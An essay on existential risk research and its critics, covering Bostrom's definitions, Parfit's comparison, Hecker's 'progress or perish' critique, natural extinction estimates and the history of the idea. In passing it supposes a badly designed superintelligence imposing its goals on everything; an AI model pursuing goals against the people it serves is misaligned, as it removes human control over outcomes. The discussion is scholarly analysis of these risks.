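# Existential risk research and its critics on history, politics and the concept of humanity

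## What is existential risk research, and what do critics say it lacks?

Existential risk research is the academic study of threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It usually covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Novelists and nuclear scientists worried about human extinction long before the field existed, but they mostly considered one danger at a time. In their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date its beginning as a unified subject to 2002, when the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper that grouped all such dangers together as "existential risks".

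*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by whether they affect one person (personal), a group (local) or everyone (global), and by whether the harm is endurable or terminal. A life sentence is personal and terminal, a worldwide recession is global and endurable, and genocide is terminal for a people but, in this scheme, local. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan because he expected humanity as a whole to recover from either.

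He thought this class of risk needed its own study because people ordinarily manage risk by trial and error, and they could not try again after extinction. Existing institutions developed to deal with smaller disasters. Protection from extinction is also a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so markets will tend to supply too little of it.

### Institutes and money

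Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the paper appeared. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which was initially set up for three years but lasted nineteen. Much of the field's vocabulary came from the institute. It closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement attributes the closure to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg, a long-standing researcher there, wrote in a final report of "gradual suffocation" by the faculty, a phrase that Daily Nous relayed to the wider profession in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. Both the closing statement and Sandberg's report come from the institute's side.

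The other main British centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, is still open. The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the cosmologist Martin Rees set it up in 2012, and its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. Its *About us* page lists a full-time team of fourteen, working on biological, environmental and AI risks. American counterparts include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (founded in 2011) and the Future of Life Institute (2014). When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, it claimed that AI companies and government agencies now pursue topics it was once almost alone in studying.

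Much of the money has come from people who made fortunes in technology. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, lists Tallinn, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among the field's supporters, "financial and otherwise". Musk gave money to the Oxford institute, as 404 Media reported in *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*. The Cambridge centre had received a little over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* entry, which is not much for a staff of that size.

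Effective altruism brought the largest change in the field's fortunes. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and directs donations and careers accordingly. Beard and Torres credit it with helping to found new centres and keeping older ones going. They estimate that around 2020 a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists who held to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority or the overriding one. They also suggest that some researchers may have kept criticism to themselves for fear of losing funding.

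### What counts as an existential risk

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) state this definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a short report from the Oxford institute, as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Many people still use the term in roughly this sense. The fundraising page of the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* refers to risks to "the existence of our entire species", and a recent review article, *Extinction of the human species*, treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable for its purposes.

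Cotton-Barratt and Ord then describe a case that this definition gets wrong. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth. Its surveillance is so complete that nobody can rebel, and there is no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades, and everyone dies. On the extinction definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. But once the regime had locked itself in, something was eventually going to wipe out humanity, and nothing good was going to happen in the meantime. The worst of the damage came with the takeover, so a definition should count the takeover as the catastrophe.

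Bostrom's definition does cover the tyranny. In 2002 he called a risk existential if it would, were it to happen, wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013 he was writing of "premature" extinction and of potential for "desirable future development". The tyranny destroys that potential as soon as it becomes permanent, whatever the volcano does later. Bostrom's definition is also the older of the two in print. It included more than extinction from the start, and the volcano example came later to explain why that was sensible.

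The only new element is the word "potential", and the 2002 paper shows what Bostrom meant by it. He divided existential risks into four kinds. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, humanity survives but never develops into posthumanity, his word for a society of beings with far greater intellectual and physical capacities and far longer lives than ours. In a shriek, some posthuman society arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, as when one badly designed superintelligence imposes its goals on everything. A whimper is a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses the things we value. Three of the four kinds are therefore defined by reference to a posthuman future, and a stable world government that permanently halted technological progress would count as a crunch. Bostrom conceded that nobody can say which scenarios are shrieks without first saying what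 is desirable.

In a variation on the tyranny example, the regime takes power but there is a slight chance that humanity will one day escape. If the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the sort of event that people ought to prevent for the same reasons as extinction. If it does count and humanity escapes, a "permanent" loss turns out to have been temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they propose defining an existential catastrophe as anything that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

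Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flourishing future is worth 100, that it was certain before the takeover, and that life under the regime is worth nothing. If the chance of escape is 5 per cent, the takeover is an existential catastrophe that cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If the regime later removes the last chance of escape, expected value falls from 5 to 0. This is a second existential catastrophe, because the loss is measured as a fraction of the expected value that remained. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one existential hope.

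Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, whereas Bostrom's 2002 paper relies on subjective estimates. The paper therefore counts the first atomic test as an existential risk, because some physicists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, even though this was physically impossible. Judged by objective probabilities, atmospheric ignition never threatened any part of humanity's future.

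In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the best-known popular account of the subject, Toby Ord drops the expected-value wording and counts a risk as existential if it threatens to destroy "humanity's longterm potential". This is close to Bostrom's definition, with "humanity" in place of "Earth-originating intelligent life". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves suggests that a definition by potential and one by expected value amount to the same thing once "potential" is properly understood, though she admits that her argument is not watertight.

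The further a definition of existential risk moves beyond extinction, the better it handles unusual cases, but the harder it is for people to agree on when it applies. Anyone can check whether people are still alive, but judging whether most of the expected value of the future has been lost depends on what is valuable and how likely we are to achieve it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord deliberately leave open what is valuable ("value" is whatever we care about), and they advise using the simpler term "extinction risk" wherever it is sufficient.

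### Parfit's three outcomes

To argue that the loss of future potential is a catastrophe in its own right, on top of the deaths, existential risk researchers usually use a comparison from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Bostrom (2013) adopts it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

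Parfit supposed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. They are right if only deaths count. With about eight billion people alive, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second a further 80 million. Parfit believed that the second step was much the greater, because those 80 million could have had children and rebuilt. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history might still lie ahead. Beard and Torres report a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan that some 500 trillion people could yet live if humanity lasts another ten million years. On that figure, the second step removes over 60,000 times as many lives as the first, almost all of them future lives.

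This argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the survivors would recover. Bostrom was not sure they would, because after a collapse people might find the easily mined coal, oil and metals gone and never rebuild a technological society. In that case, the war that kills 99 per cent is already an existential catastrophe (a crunch), and the deaths of the remaining 1 per cent take away far less than Parfit thought. The second assumption is that it is a loss when people who would have had good lives never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson disagreed, arguing that we should make people happy but that creating happy people is morally neutral. Someone who agrees with him can still think extinction terrible, because of the deaths and for other reasons, but not because 500 trillion future people would never exist.

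Researchers who accept both assumptions quickly arrive at a rule such as Bostrom's Maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. By the same reasoning, the permanent tyranny is a loss comparable to extinction, since both cancel the long future that made Parfit's last step so large.

### The charges

Critics of the field have made at least four complaints, often several at once. Separating them is useful because a reply to one may not address the others.

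In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) object that Bostrom reasons backward from possible endings. In their account, he sets a list of final disasters against an imagined posthuman success and judges the present by its distance from each. This objection would apply even if every scenario on the list were well researched.

The complaint about history is that the field does not know its predecessors. Hecker argues that researchers believe they are almost alone with their concerns because they have not read earlier thinkers on technology and human survival, above all Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders. Researchers could in principle repair this omission by reading them.

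Critics also say the field lacks political theory and an account of social conditions: who creates the dangers, who profits from them, and who decides what to do. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) direct this criticism at what they call the techno-utopian approach, the field's most influential framework. They argue that its moral assumptions are hidden in abstract definitions and out of step with what most people want. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) make the criticism from security studies, warning of the power that people could claim in the name of keeping humanity safe. A sympathetic essay in E-International Relations, *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* (2022), notes a similar gap. It urges scholars of world politics to take up the subject and describes their research community and that of existential risk as largely disconnected.

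The last criticism is that nobody in the field defines the "humanity" to be saved. Hecker draws on the post-war philosophers to make this point. Schuster and Woods draw on Theodor Adorno's complaint that "humanity" can become a solemn word that hides the differences between the powerful and the hungry. In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, Schuster adds that Bostrom's definition protects neither human life as such nor all life, and that the life it protects might one day be artificial intelligence. A researcher could read all of Arendt and model the behaviour of states and companies in detail without settling what "humanity" means.

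Some of these critics are insiders. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* page lists Luke Kemp and SJ Beard as members of the Cambridge centre. Beard and Hobson edited the 2024 anthology that reprints Cremer and Kemp's paper. In their history of the field for the same volume, Beard and Torres write that most people who heard that the early field aimed to subjugate nature and create 10<sup>46</sup> future people would probably find it absurd. They also describe a newer strand of research that starts from social and ecological systems and accepts a plurality of ethical views.

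Hecker's charge, made in 2018, is also partly out of date. Matthew Connelly, a historian, became director of the Cambridge centre in July 2023 (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *CSER new Director*, 2023). S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, collective action and the governing of catastrophic risks, succeeded him in March 2025 (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Sonja Amadae*). The field now has room for people from these disciplines, though appointing them does not by itself change what its theories contain.

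## How does starting from possible endings shape the view of the future?

Hecker's main argument concerns the field's starting point, so hiring historians and political scientists does not answer it. Existential risk researchers start with end-time scenarios, descriptions of how human history might end, and work back to what people should do now. Hecker grants that this approach is new and gives researchers an unusually detached view of human affairs, but argues that a theory that starts from extinction soon becomes a theory about technology.

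### From extinction to technology

Hecker finds five premises running through the literature:

1. Sooner or later, humanity will face natural events that would ordinarily kill everyone, such as a massive asteroid strike or the death of the sun.
2. None of these events has to cause extinction. People could deflect the asteroid, build shelters or settle other planets.
3. Technology, including technology that nobody has thought of yet, is now the greatest source of existential risk and will remain so for the foreseeable future.
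4. Unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide.
5. People can influence the order in which discoveries arrive, and some orders are safer than others.

The claim that people could survive any natural event implies that human inaction would be partly to blame for any natural extinction. Suppose an asteroid kills everyone a million years from now. If people could have built a defence in the meantime, their failure to build one caused their deaths as much as the asteroid did. Hecker concludes that the line between natural and human-caused risk disappears, because every natural catastrophe becomes a failure to prepare. A worldwide Luddite dictatorship that permanently stopped new technology would then be an existential catastrophe, even if it treated its subjects well, because it would leave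 their descendants defenceless.

If technology is also the greatest danger, humanity must keep developing it to survive nature, even though technology is more likely to kill humanity than nature is. Many inventions could both reduce and increase the danger. Engineering the climate, for example, might prevent catastrophic warming but might also cause another catastrophe. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whom Hecker cites, make a similar point about nuclear power, which reduces climate risk but can increase the risk from nuclear weapons. Hecker calls this predicament "progress or perish". Researchers now ask only how to develop technology safely, not whether to keep developing it.

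Under the last two premises, people cannot choose which capabilities they will end up with, but they can influence which come first. Hecker calls this "technology as destiny". The human future becomes an optimisation problem in which politics and ethics play a "purely instrumental, auxiliary" part. The field's policy proposals fit this description fairly well. In a report written with the Finnish foreign ministry, two Oxford groups suggested a United Nations office for reducing existential risk, political representation for future generations, and a new crime against humanity called existential risk negligence. These are large political reforms, but their purpose is to get humanity safely through a process whose direction is not up for debate.

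Hecker also notices that Bostrom often writes in the future perfect. Bostrom imagines an arbitrarily distant date and asks what will have had to happen if people are still around. He then sees only two kinds of history. In one, humanity survived, so its technology must have advanced far beyond ours. In the other, humanity died out, either because of technology or for lack of it. The second kind includes any society that stopped developing, because something would eventually have killed it.

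Starting from possible endings leaves out how long a society lasts before its end. Suppose one society halts its technology, lives well for 300,000 years and then dies in a volcanic winter, while another destroys itself next week. The first would have lasted longer than our species has so far, but viewed from a billion years ahead, both belong to the same category.

### What the lists leave unargued

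Hecker also says, too strongly, that "existential catastrophe" and "end of technological development" have become synonyms in the theory. In 2013 Bostrom replaced his bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four more sober classes, defined in terms of technological maturity, by which he means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. "Human extinction" covers extinction before maturity. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing and recovering, or levels off. In "flawed realization", humanity reaches maturity but irreparably wastes most of what it could have achieved. In "subsequent ruination", humanity reaches maturity without such a flaw, but something later ruins its prospects, perhaps a hostile alien civilisation.

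In the last two classes, humanity has all the technology it could want, and the catastrophe happens anyway. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realization is an immensely rich and capable world in which machines without consciousness have replaced people, so nobody is there to enjoy it. Technology alone cannot rule this out, and recognising it as a failure requires an ethical view about what is valuable.

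Hecker's argument is stronger on stagnation. Bostrom says that extinction and permanent stagnation are "specified by purely descriptive criteria", whereas the other two classes depend on value judgements. Deciding whether a society has permanently stagnated requires checking its technology, but not asking whether its people are free or happy, or would want to live any other way.

A calculation in the 2002 paper relies on the same kind of assumption. Bostrom describes a "direct" way to estimate the chance that humanity will create a posthuman world, which is to give each type of disaster a probability, add the probabilities and subtract the total from one.

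$$P(\text{posthuman success}) = 1 - \sum_i P(\text{disaster}_i)$$

If the disasters on his list had a combined probability of 25 per cent (he thought it misguided to go any lower), the chance of success would be 75 per cent. This subtraction works only if every future is either a disaster or a posthuman success. Unless the list of disasters includes a future in which people remain roughly as they are, and are content with that, the subtraction wrongly counts that future as a posthuman success.

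Bostrom lists "technological arrest" under crunches. In the entry's only sentence, he writes that the transition to a posthuman world might prove too difficult ever to make. He does not say there why this would be a disaster.

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods criticise the habit of presenting dangers as lists. They concede that Bostrom's typologies are clear and concise. A reader can take in all the dangers at a glance, as in a government briefing. But a list leaves little room for objections or background reading, and its author's assumptions can pass "unmarked and unargued". It also encourages the reader to decide quickly and to rely on the officials and technical experts who seem best placed to carry out the decision. Schuster and Woods think the jargon term "technological arrest" has this effect. Bostrom's rule Maxipok requires only an "okay outcome", but they point out that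 under this rule "to just be okay is not okay", because an outcome in which people simply stay human does not qualify.

Some of this is unfair to the 2002 paper. Bostrom ranked his bangs by rough probability, from the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology down to runaway global warming, and said he meant the ranking to start a discussion. He gave each of his four categories a catch-all entry for anything unforeseen. He also considered crunches much less probable than bangs and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking, which implies spending little effort on preventing contented stagnation.

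The complaint is right, though, about the entry that matters most. Late in the paper, Bostrom argues that we should not blame technology for existential risk, because without it we would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster. He bases this on his definition, which already counts a failure to develop technological civilisation as a crunch, rather than on natural threats such as asteroids.

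There are therefore two arguments for "progress or perish", and Hecker's premises cover only one. The argument from nature is that a species without advanced technology will eventually die out because of hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes. The argument from value, which does not depend on facts about such hazards, is that a species that never reaches technological maturity has suffered an enormous loss even if it lives as long as the Earth does.

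Bostrom defended the argument from value in 2013. A mature civilisation could settle space and use matter and energy far more efficiently, and so could bring about astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Giving up that chance for ever is, he says, "prima facie" an enormous loss. The reasoning is good if a future is better for having more good lives in it, an assumption Narveson rejected. Schuster and Woods object instead that technology is a poor measure of whether a culture has stopped developing. They recall the story that Picasso, on seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, said that we have invented nothing. The paintings still move people, and nobody considers them the product of a lower plateau. The example shows that some valuable things do not improve with technology, but it does not count against the claim Bostrom needs, which is that a world with vastly more people leading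 much longer lives would be vastly better.

### Is the destination fixed?

Hecker's fourth premise comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which calls it the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom suggests that short-term research decisions affect when people obtain an important basic capability, but not whether they eventually do. If governments refuse to fund a line of research, someone will later find an indirect route to the same result, or general advances will make the neglected route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort.

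Bostrom offers this conjecture as a bold version of a milder expectation, that people will obtain most such capabilities in the long run. The conjecture would be false if some possible technology were too difficult ever to develop, or if people never developed an important technology that they could have, even though research in general continued. Bostrom says that readers may find the underlying idea plausible and still look for exceptions. The EA Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* is less careful, because it drops the words "important basic" and extends the claim to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow.

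Hecker takes the conjecture to mean that development either runs to completion or stops altogether, so humanity cannot turn down one capability while pursuing the rest. This is a fair reading of Bostrom's wording. But the reasons Bostrom gives explain only why a technology that nobody funds tends to become cheaper as neighbouring fields advance, not why people could not maintain a ban.

In 2002, Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, "at least in today's world", with its many autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance. On this account, development is inevitable because states and companies are rivals and can see little of one another's work. Hecker is right that Bostrom describes capabilities as if they existed independently, before anyone discovered them, but his best reason for thinking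 that nobody can refuse one rests on political conditions, which could change.

Hecker describes the resulting mixture using two common beliefs about technical change that the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished in *Autonomous Technology*. The first, which Winner calls voluntarism, is that people consciously choose their technologies and are responsible for them. The second is that technology has escaped control and drives itself. Winner's main example of the second view is the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, who wrote that man is "reduced to the level of a catalyst". Bostrom sounds like Ellul when he compares inventions to mathematical proofs that somebody else would soon have found, but like a voluntarist when he asks people to manage the order of discoveries.

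Both views can be true at once, because the set of capabilities that people will one day have may be fixed while the dates, the order and the owners remain open. Bostrom also leaves open whether or how people will use a capability once they have it, and he says that in a rerun of history there might have been no Industrial Revolution.

If competition between states and companies is too strong to allow a ban, it may also be too strong to allow a deliberate change in the order in which technologies are developed. Bostrom partly admits this when he says that our power to affect the sequence depends on "how we define 'we'". He could reply that a delay can be useful even if it is imperfectly enforced. A single breach defeats a ban on a self-replicating weapon, but a programme designed to slow the weapon by ten years would still gain most of that time despite minor breaches.

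### How soon would we perish?

The urgency of "progress or perish" depends on how soon natural causes would wipe out a species that stopped developing its technology, and there are estimates of that.

Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, nearly all of it from supervolcanic eruptions. A thousand-year halt lasts ten centuries, so the natural risk during the halt is

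$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10\,000}\right)^{10} \approx 0.001$$

or about 1 in 1,000. Ord does not claim precision for his estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are only supposed to show "the right order of magnitude". Bostrom, for what it is worth, left supervolcanoes out of his 2002 list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity.

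A more cautious approach is to ask how high the natural risk could be. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They conclude that the annual probability of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The reasoning is roughly that, at a constant annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been about one in ten, which is low but plausible.

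The table gives the probability of natural extinction during halts of different lengths, assuming constant risk. The middle column uses Ord's estimate and the two on the right use the ceilings.

| Length of halt | 1 in 10,000 per century | 1 in 87,000 per year | 1 in 14,000 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 years | 1.0% | 11% | 51% |
| 100,000 years | 9.5% | 68% | 99.9% |
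| 1 million years | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The true risk may be far below these ceilings, which are upper bounds rather than estimates. But the ceilings could also be too low. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that a long record of survival is less reassuring than it looks, because only observers on planets where no natural disaster has killed everybody can look back on their record.

On Ord's figures, the argument from nature is sound over hundreds of thousands of years but has almost no force over a thousand. He puts the existential risk from all sources this century at 1 in 6. Suppose that this is the risk of carrying on without a halt, and that humanity is safe afterwards. A thousand-year halt would improve the overall chance of survival if it reduced that risk from 16.67 per cent to anything below 16.58 per cent, which a thousand years of extra thought might well do.

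Waiting also does very little harm by the field's own reasoning. A thousand years is a millionth of the billion years that Parfit thought the Earth might remain habitable. Bostrom says the priority is to get onto a track that eventually makes good use of most of the reachable resources, and he calls a delay of several million years "brief" in this context.

The calculation makes the halt look better than it would be, because stopping new technology does not remove the dangers of existing technology. Ord puts the existential risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each per century, so each is ten times as dangerous as all natural risks combined. If those risks stayed the same for ten centuries, the total risk during the halt would be about 3 per cent, nearly all of it caused by humans. The halt would then improve the overall chance of survival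 only if it reduced the later danger from 16.67 per cent to below about 14 per cent, a much larger reduction than one to 16.58 per cent.

### A pause and a permanent stop

None of this contradicts what Bostrom wrote. In 2002 he used "crunch" to mean that humanity's development was "permanently thwarted", and in 2013 he used "stagnation" to mean that humanity never reached maturity. A society that stops developing for a thousand years and then resumes has suffered neither. Bostrom even says that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best, and that acquiring some capabilities before people have enough insight and coordination might invariably doom a civilisation. Hecker omits the word "permanent" when writing that regress and stalemate would both be existential catastrophes in this theory, and so leaves out most of the theory's allowance for delay.

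Bostrom made that slip easier by comparing present-day humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could sit safely on the launch pad for a long time or drift safely in space, but if it only hovers, it will run out of fuel and crash. He infers that humanity should look for a safe trajectory rather than try to prolong its present state.

Whether this analogy works as an argument against pausing technological development depends on what the fuel represents. If nature were the only danger, humanity could expect to survive a pause for hundreds of thousands of years, on Ord's estimate. A pause is dangerous because people already have destructive weapons and are using up easily mined resources. Disarmament and recycling might make a long pause safer without further technological development.

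In one version of the theory, even a short delay is a catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom observed that many people alive at the time very much wanted not to die and would like the chance to become posthuman. If "desirable" is defined to give special weight to their wishes, a smooth transition eighty years later would itself be an existential disaster, because it would come too late for almost all of them. He called this a "loaded" assumption and left the matter unresolved. This version is hard to reconcile with his later remark about several million years.

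A better reason to worry about a long halt is that it might never end. Some authority would need great powers of surveillance and enforcement to hold back every laboratory in the world for a thousand years, and it might not give those powers up. Bostrom notes that global coordination on that scale would create serious existential risks of its own, including permanent stagnation under a repressive regime. If, to invent a number, one such halt in a hundred became permanent, anyone who considers permanent stagnation nearly as bad as extinction would have to regard that 1 per cent as ten times worse than the natural risk during the halt. The case for a long halt therefore depends on whether political institutions can stop research and later let it resume, which a list of natural and technological hazards does little to establish.

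### Changing the order, and waiting to choose

Existential risk researchers usually recommend redirecting technological development rather than halting it. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, this means supporting research on vaccines and antiviral drugs and delaying work on biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it means having defences in place before many independent powers can attack. He also wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help people cope with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

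This softens "progress or perish" somewhat. People who follow the principle can oppose a particular technology while it is dangerous without opposing technology in general. But Hecker could fairly say that the principle still treats the future as a scheduling problem. It also still requires political judgements. Bostrom calls an advance "neutral" if it helps attack and defence equally, unless "countries we identify as responsible" make it, in which case he welcomes it. He does not say who "we" are or how we are to identify such countries.

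*Notes on Differential Technological Development*, by the physicist Nielsen (2024), makes some of this explicit. People usually take the alignment problem to be getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Nielsen recasts it as the problem of aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, above all the market, with differential technological development. Political scientists and economists can then contribute to the theory, since firms will not slow a profitable technology merely because a philosopher has ranked it as dangerous.

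Ord's reply goes further by separating survival from the choice of a future. He wants humanity first to reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The EA Forum post *What is existential security* explains that this does not require zero risk. The yearly risk must either be extremely low and roughly stable or keep falling, because even a small constant risk makes catastrophe practically certain eventually.

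If, to use invented numbers, the risk is 1 in 10 this century and halves in every century after that, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent. If it stays at 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance is zero. Ord's argument therefore requires people to reduce even the natural risk eventually, which will probably take better technology. He keeps this part of "progress or perish", but in the introduction to *The Precipice* he traces the present danger to a gap between humanity's power, which has grown quickly, and its wisdom, which has hardly grown. He says that humanity lacks "maturity, coordination and foresight", which engineering alone cannot supply.

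Ord wants humanity, once it is safe, to reflect seriously on which future is best before committing to one. This is hard to reconcile with either Hecker's picture of a theory in which technological maturity is the destination and nobody discusses it, or a strict reading of the completion conjecture. A long period of reflection is only possible if people can leave some capabilities alone while they think, or obtain them and decline to use them.

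Ord, however, postpones the discussion. He writes that reflecting now would do no harm but is not the most urgent task, and that once humanity has set about reaching safety, "the rest can wait". A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that some of it cannot wait, because people need to answer several philosophical questions to know which existential risks to reduce and how much reducing them matters. Permanent stagnation is the obvious example. If a contented society that never reaches technological maturity is a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, people should already be spending money to prevent it, but if it is one of the ways things could turn out well, they should spend that money on keeping people alive.

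## What does the field leave out about history?

When Ord writes that reflection can wait until humanity is safe, he assumes that the danger is unusually high now and will later pass. Much of the field's case depends on this claim about history. Critics have more often made the simpler complaint that existential risk researchers thought their subject was newer than it was.

### How neglected was the subject?

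Hecker quotes researchers who describe themselves as nearly alone. Martin Rees wrote in 2017 that "only a small community of serious thinkers" had addressed existential risks. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that "three serious books and one major paper" had appeared in recent years. In 2013 he reported finding 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction" in Scopus, a database of academic publications.

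Schuster and Woods report in *Endgame Philosophy* that they ran a similar search in March 2020. They also searched JSTOR, which mainly holds work in the humanities and social sciences.

| Search term | Scopus, 2013 | Scopus, 2020 | JSTOR, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| human extinction | fewer than 50 | 100 | 66,809 |
| dung beetles | 900 | 2,103 | not given |
| genocide | not given | 7,166 | 43,926 |
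| extinction | not given | 138,280 | 134,089 |
| existential risk | not given | just over 100 | just over 100 |

Schuster and Woods conclude that a huge amount of research existed and that Bostrom missed it because he looked only for his own terms.

The two Scopus columns are roughly comparable, and they support Bostrom. Papers on human extinction at least doubled between 2013 and 2020, but so did papers on dung beetles. There were at least 18 dung beetle papers for every extinction paper in 2013, and 21 in 2020.

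JSTOR searches the full text of books and articles, so its counts include passing mentions, whereas an ordinary Scopus search covers only titles, abstracts and keywords. The JSTOR figure of 66,809 for "human extinction" is also suspiciously high. It is half the number of JSTOR items that mention extinction at all, and one and a half times the number that mention genocide. Schuster and Woods probably searched for the two words separately, which would pick up any article that mentions humans and extinction, including one about hunters and mammoths. Their figure for "existential risk" is so low that they probably searched for it as an exact phrase.

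The critics have a better argument that does not depend on these numbers. Someone who searches for "human extinction" will miss most of the research on nuclear war, pandemics and engineered weapons, because researchers in those areas rarely use the phrase. If Rees and Bostrom meant that scholars had ignored these dangers, they were wrong. Bostrom could reply that influenza researchers do not usually ask whether a pandemic could kill everyone, and that hardly anyone had compared the dangers with one another. He also claimed only that the subject received too little attention for its importance, which could be true even if he had undercounted the papers tenfold.

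Hecker argues that the field looks new only by its own practical standard. Its language, concepts and methods are partly new, but philosophers have argued for centuries about what technology does to human agency and human value, and the post-war thinkers he studies had already applied those questions to a species able to destroy itself. Hecker also found that political scientists had neglected the field too. As late as 2018, he knew of only two mentions of existential risk theory in their discipline, both made in passing by scholars of international relations.

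### Histories of an idea

Some of the missing history has now been written. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, published *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* in 2020. He argues that before the Enlightenment people could hardly think about human extinction, because they believed nothing of value could be permanently lost.

*Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a podcast page from Hear This Idea, gives some of his examples. Aristotle thought that people had probably perfected every art and science, and lost them again, infinitely many times. As late as the eighteenth century, Kant said he would bet everything he owned that at least one other planet in the solar system was inhabited. If minds are everywhere, or always return, the death of everyone on Earth is a local misfortune. Moynihan does not count religious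 visions of the apocalypse as an exception, because a day of judgement completes the moral order and souls live on afterwards, whereas after extinction the universe carries on with nobody left to judge it.

In *Existential risk and human extinction*, Moynihan (2020) argues that the change came with three new sciences. Geoscience uncovered the Earth's catastrophic past. Medieval scholars had explained fossils as jokes of nature, and the naturalist John Ray later suggested that the unfamiliar creatures still lived in unexplored regions. Eventually people accepted that whole species had died out. Through demography, they came to see humanity as a single biological population. Probability theory then let them estimate the chance of an event that had never happened.

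Moynihan is sympathetic to existential risk research, but his findings count against its claims to be new. Byron imagined people using steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. In 1874, 128 years before Bostrom's paper, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick described the end of humanity as "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". He was discussing what would happen if everyone refused to have children, but the thought is close to Parfit's.

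Moynihan told Hear This Idea that he wrote the book in reaction to historians who use the past to discredit present-day standards, and that he wanted to show where clear progress had taken place. In the review *Elites Against Extinction*, Harper (2021) objects that this aim led to a serious omission. The book never uses the word "eugenics", although British eugenicists were among the people most worried about human extinction between the wars.

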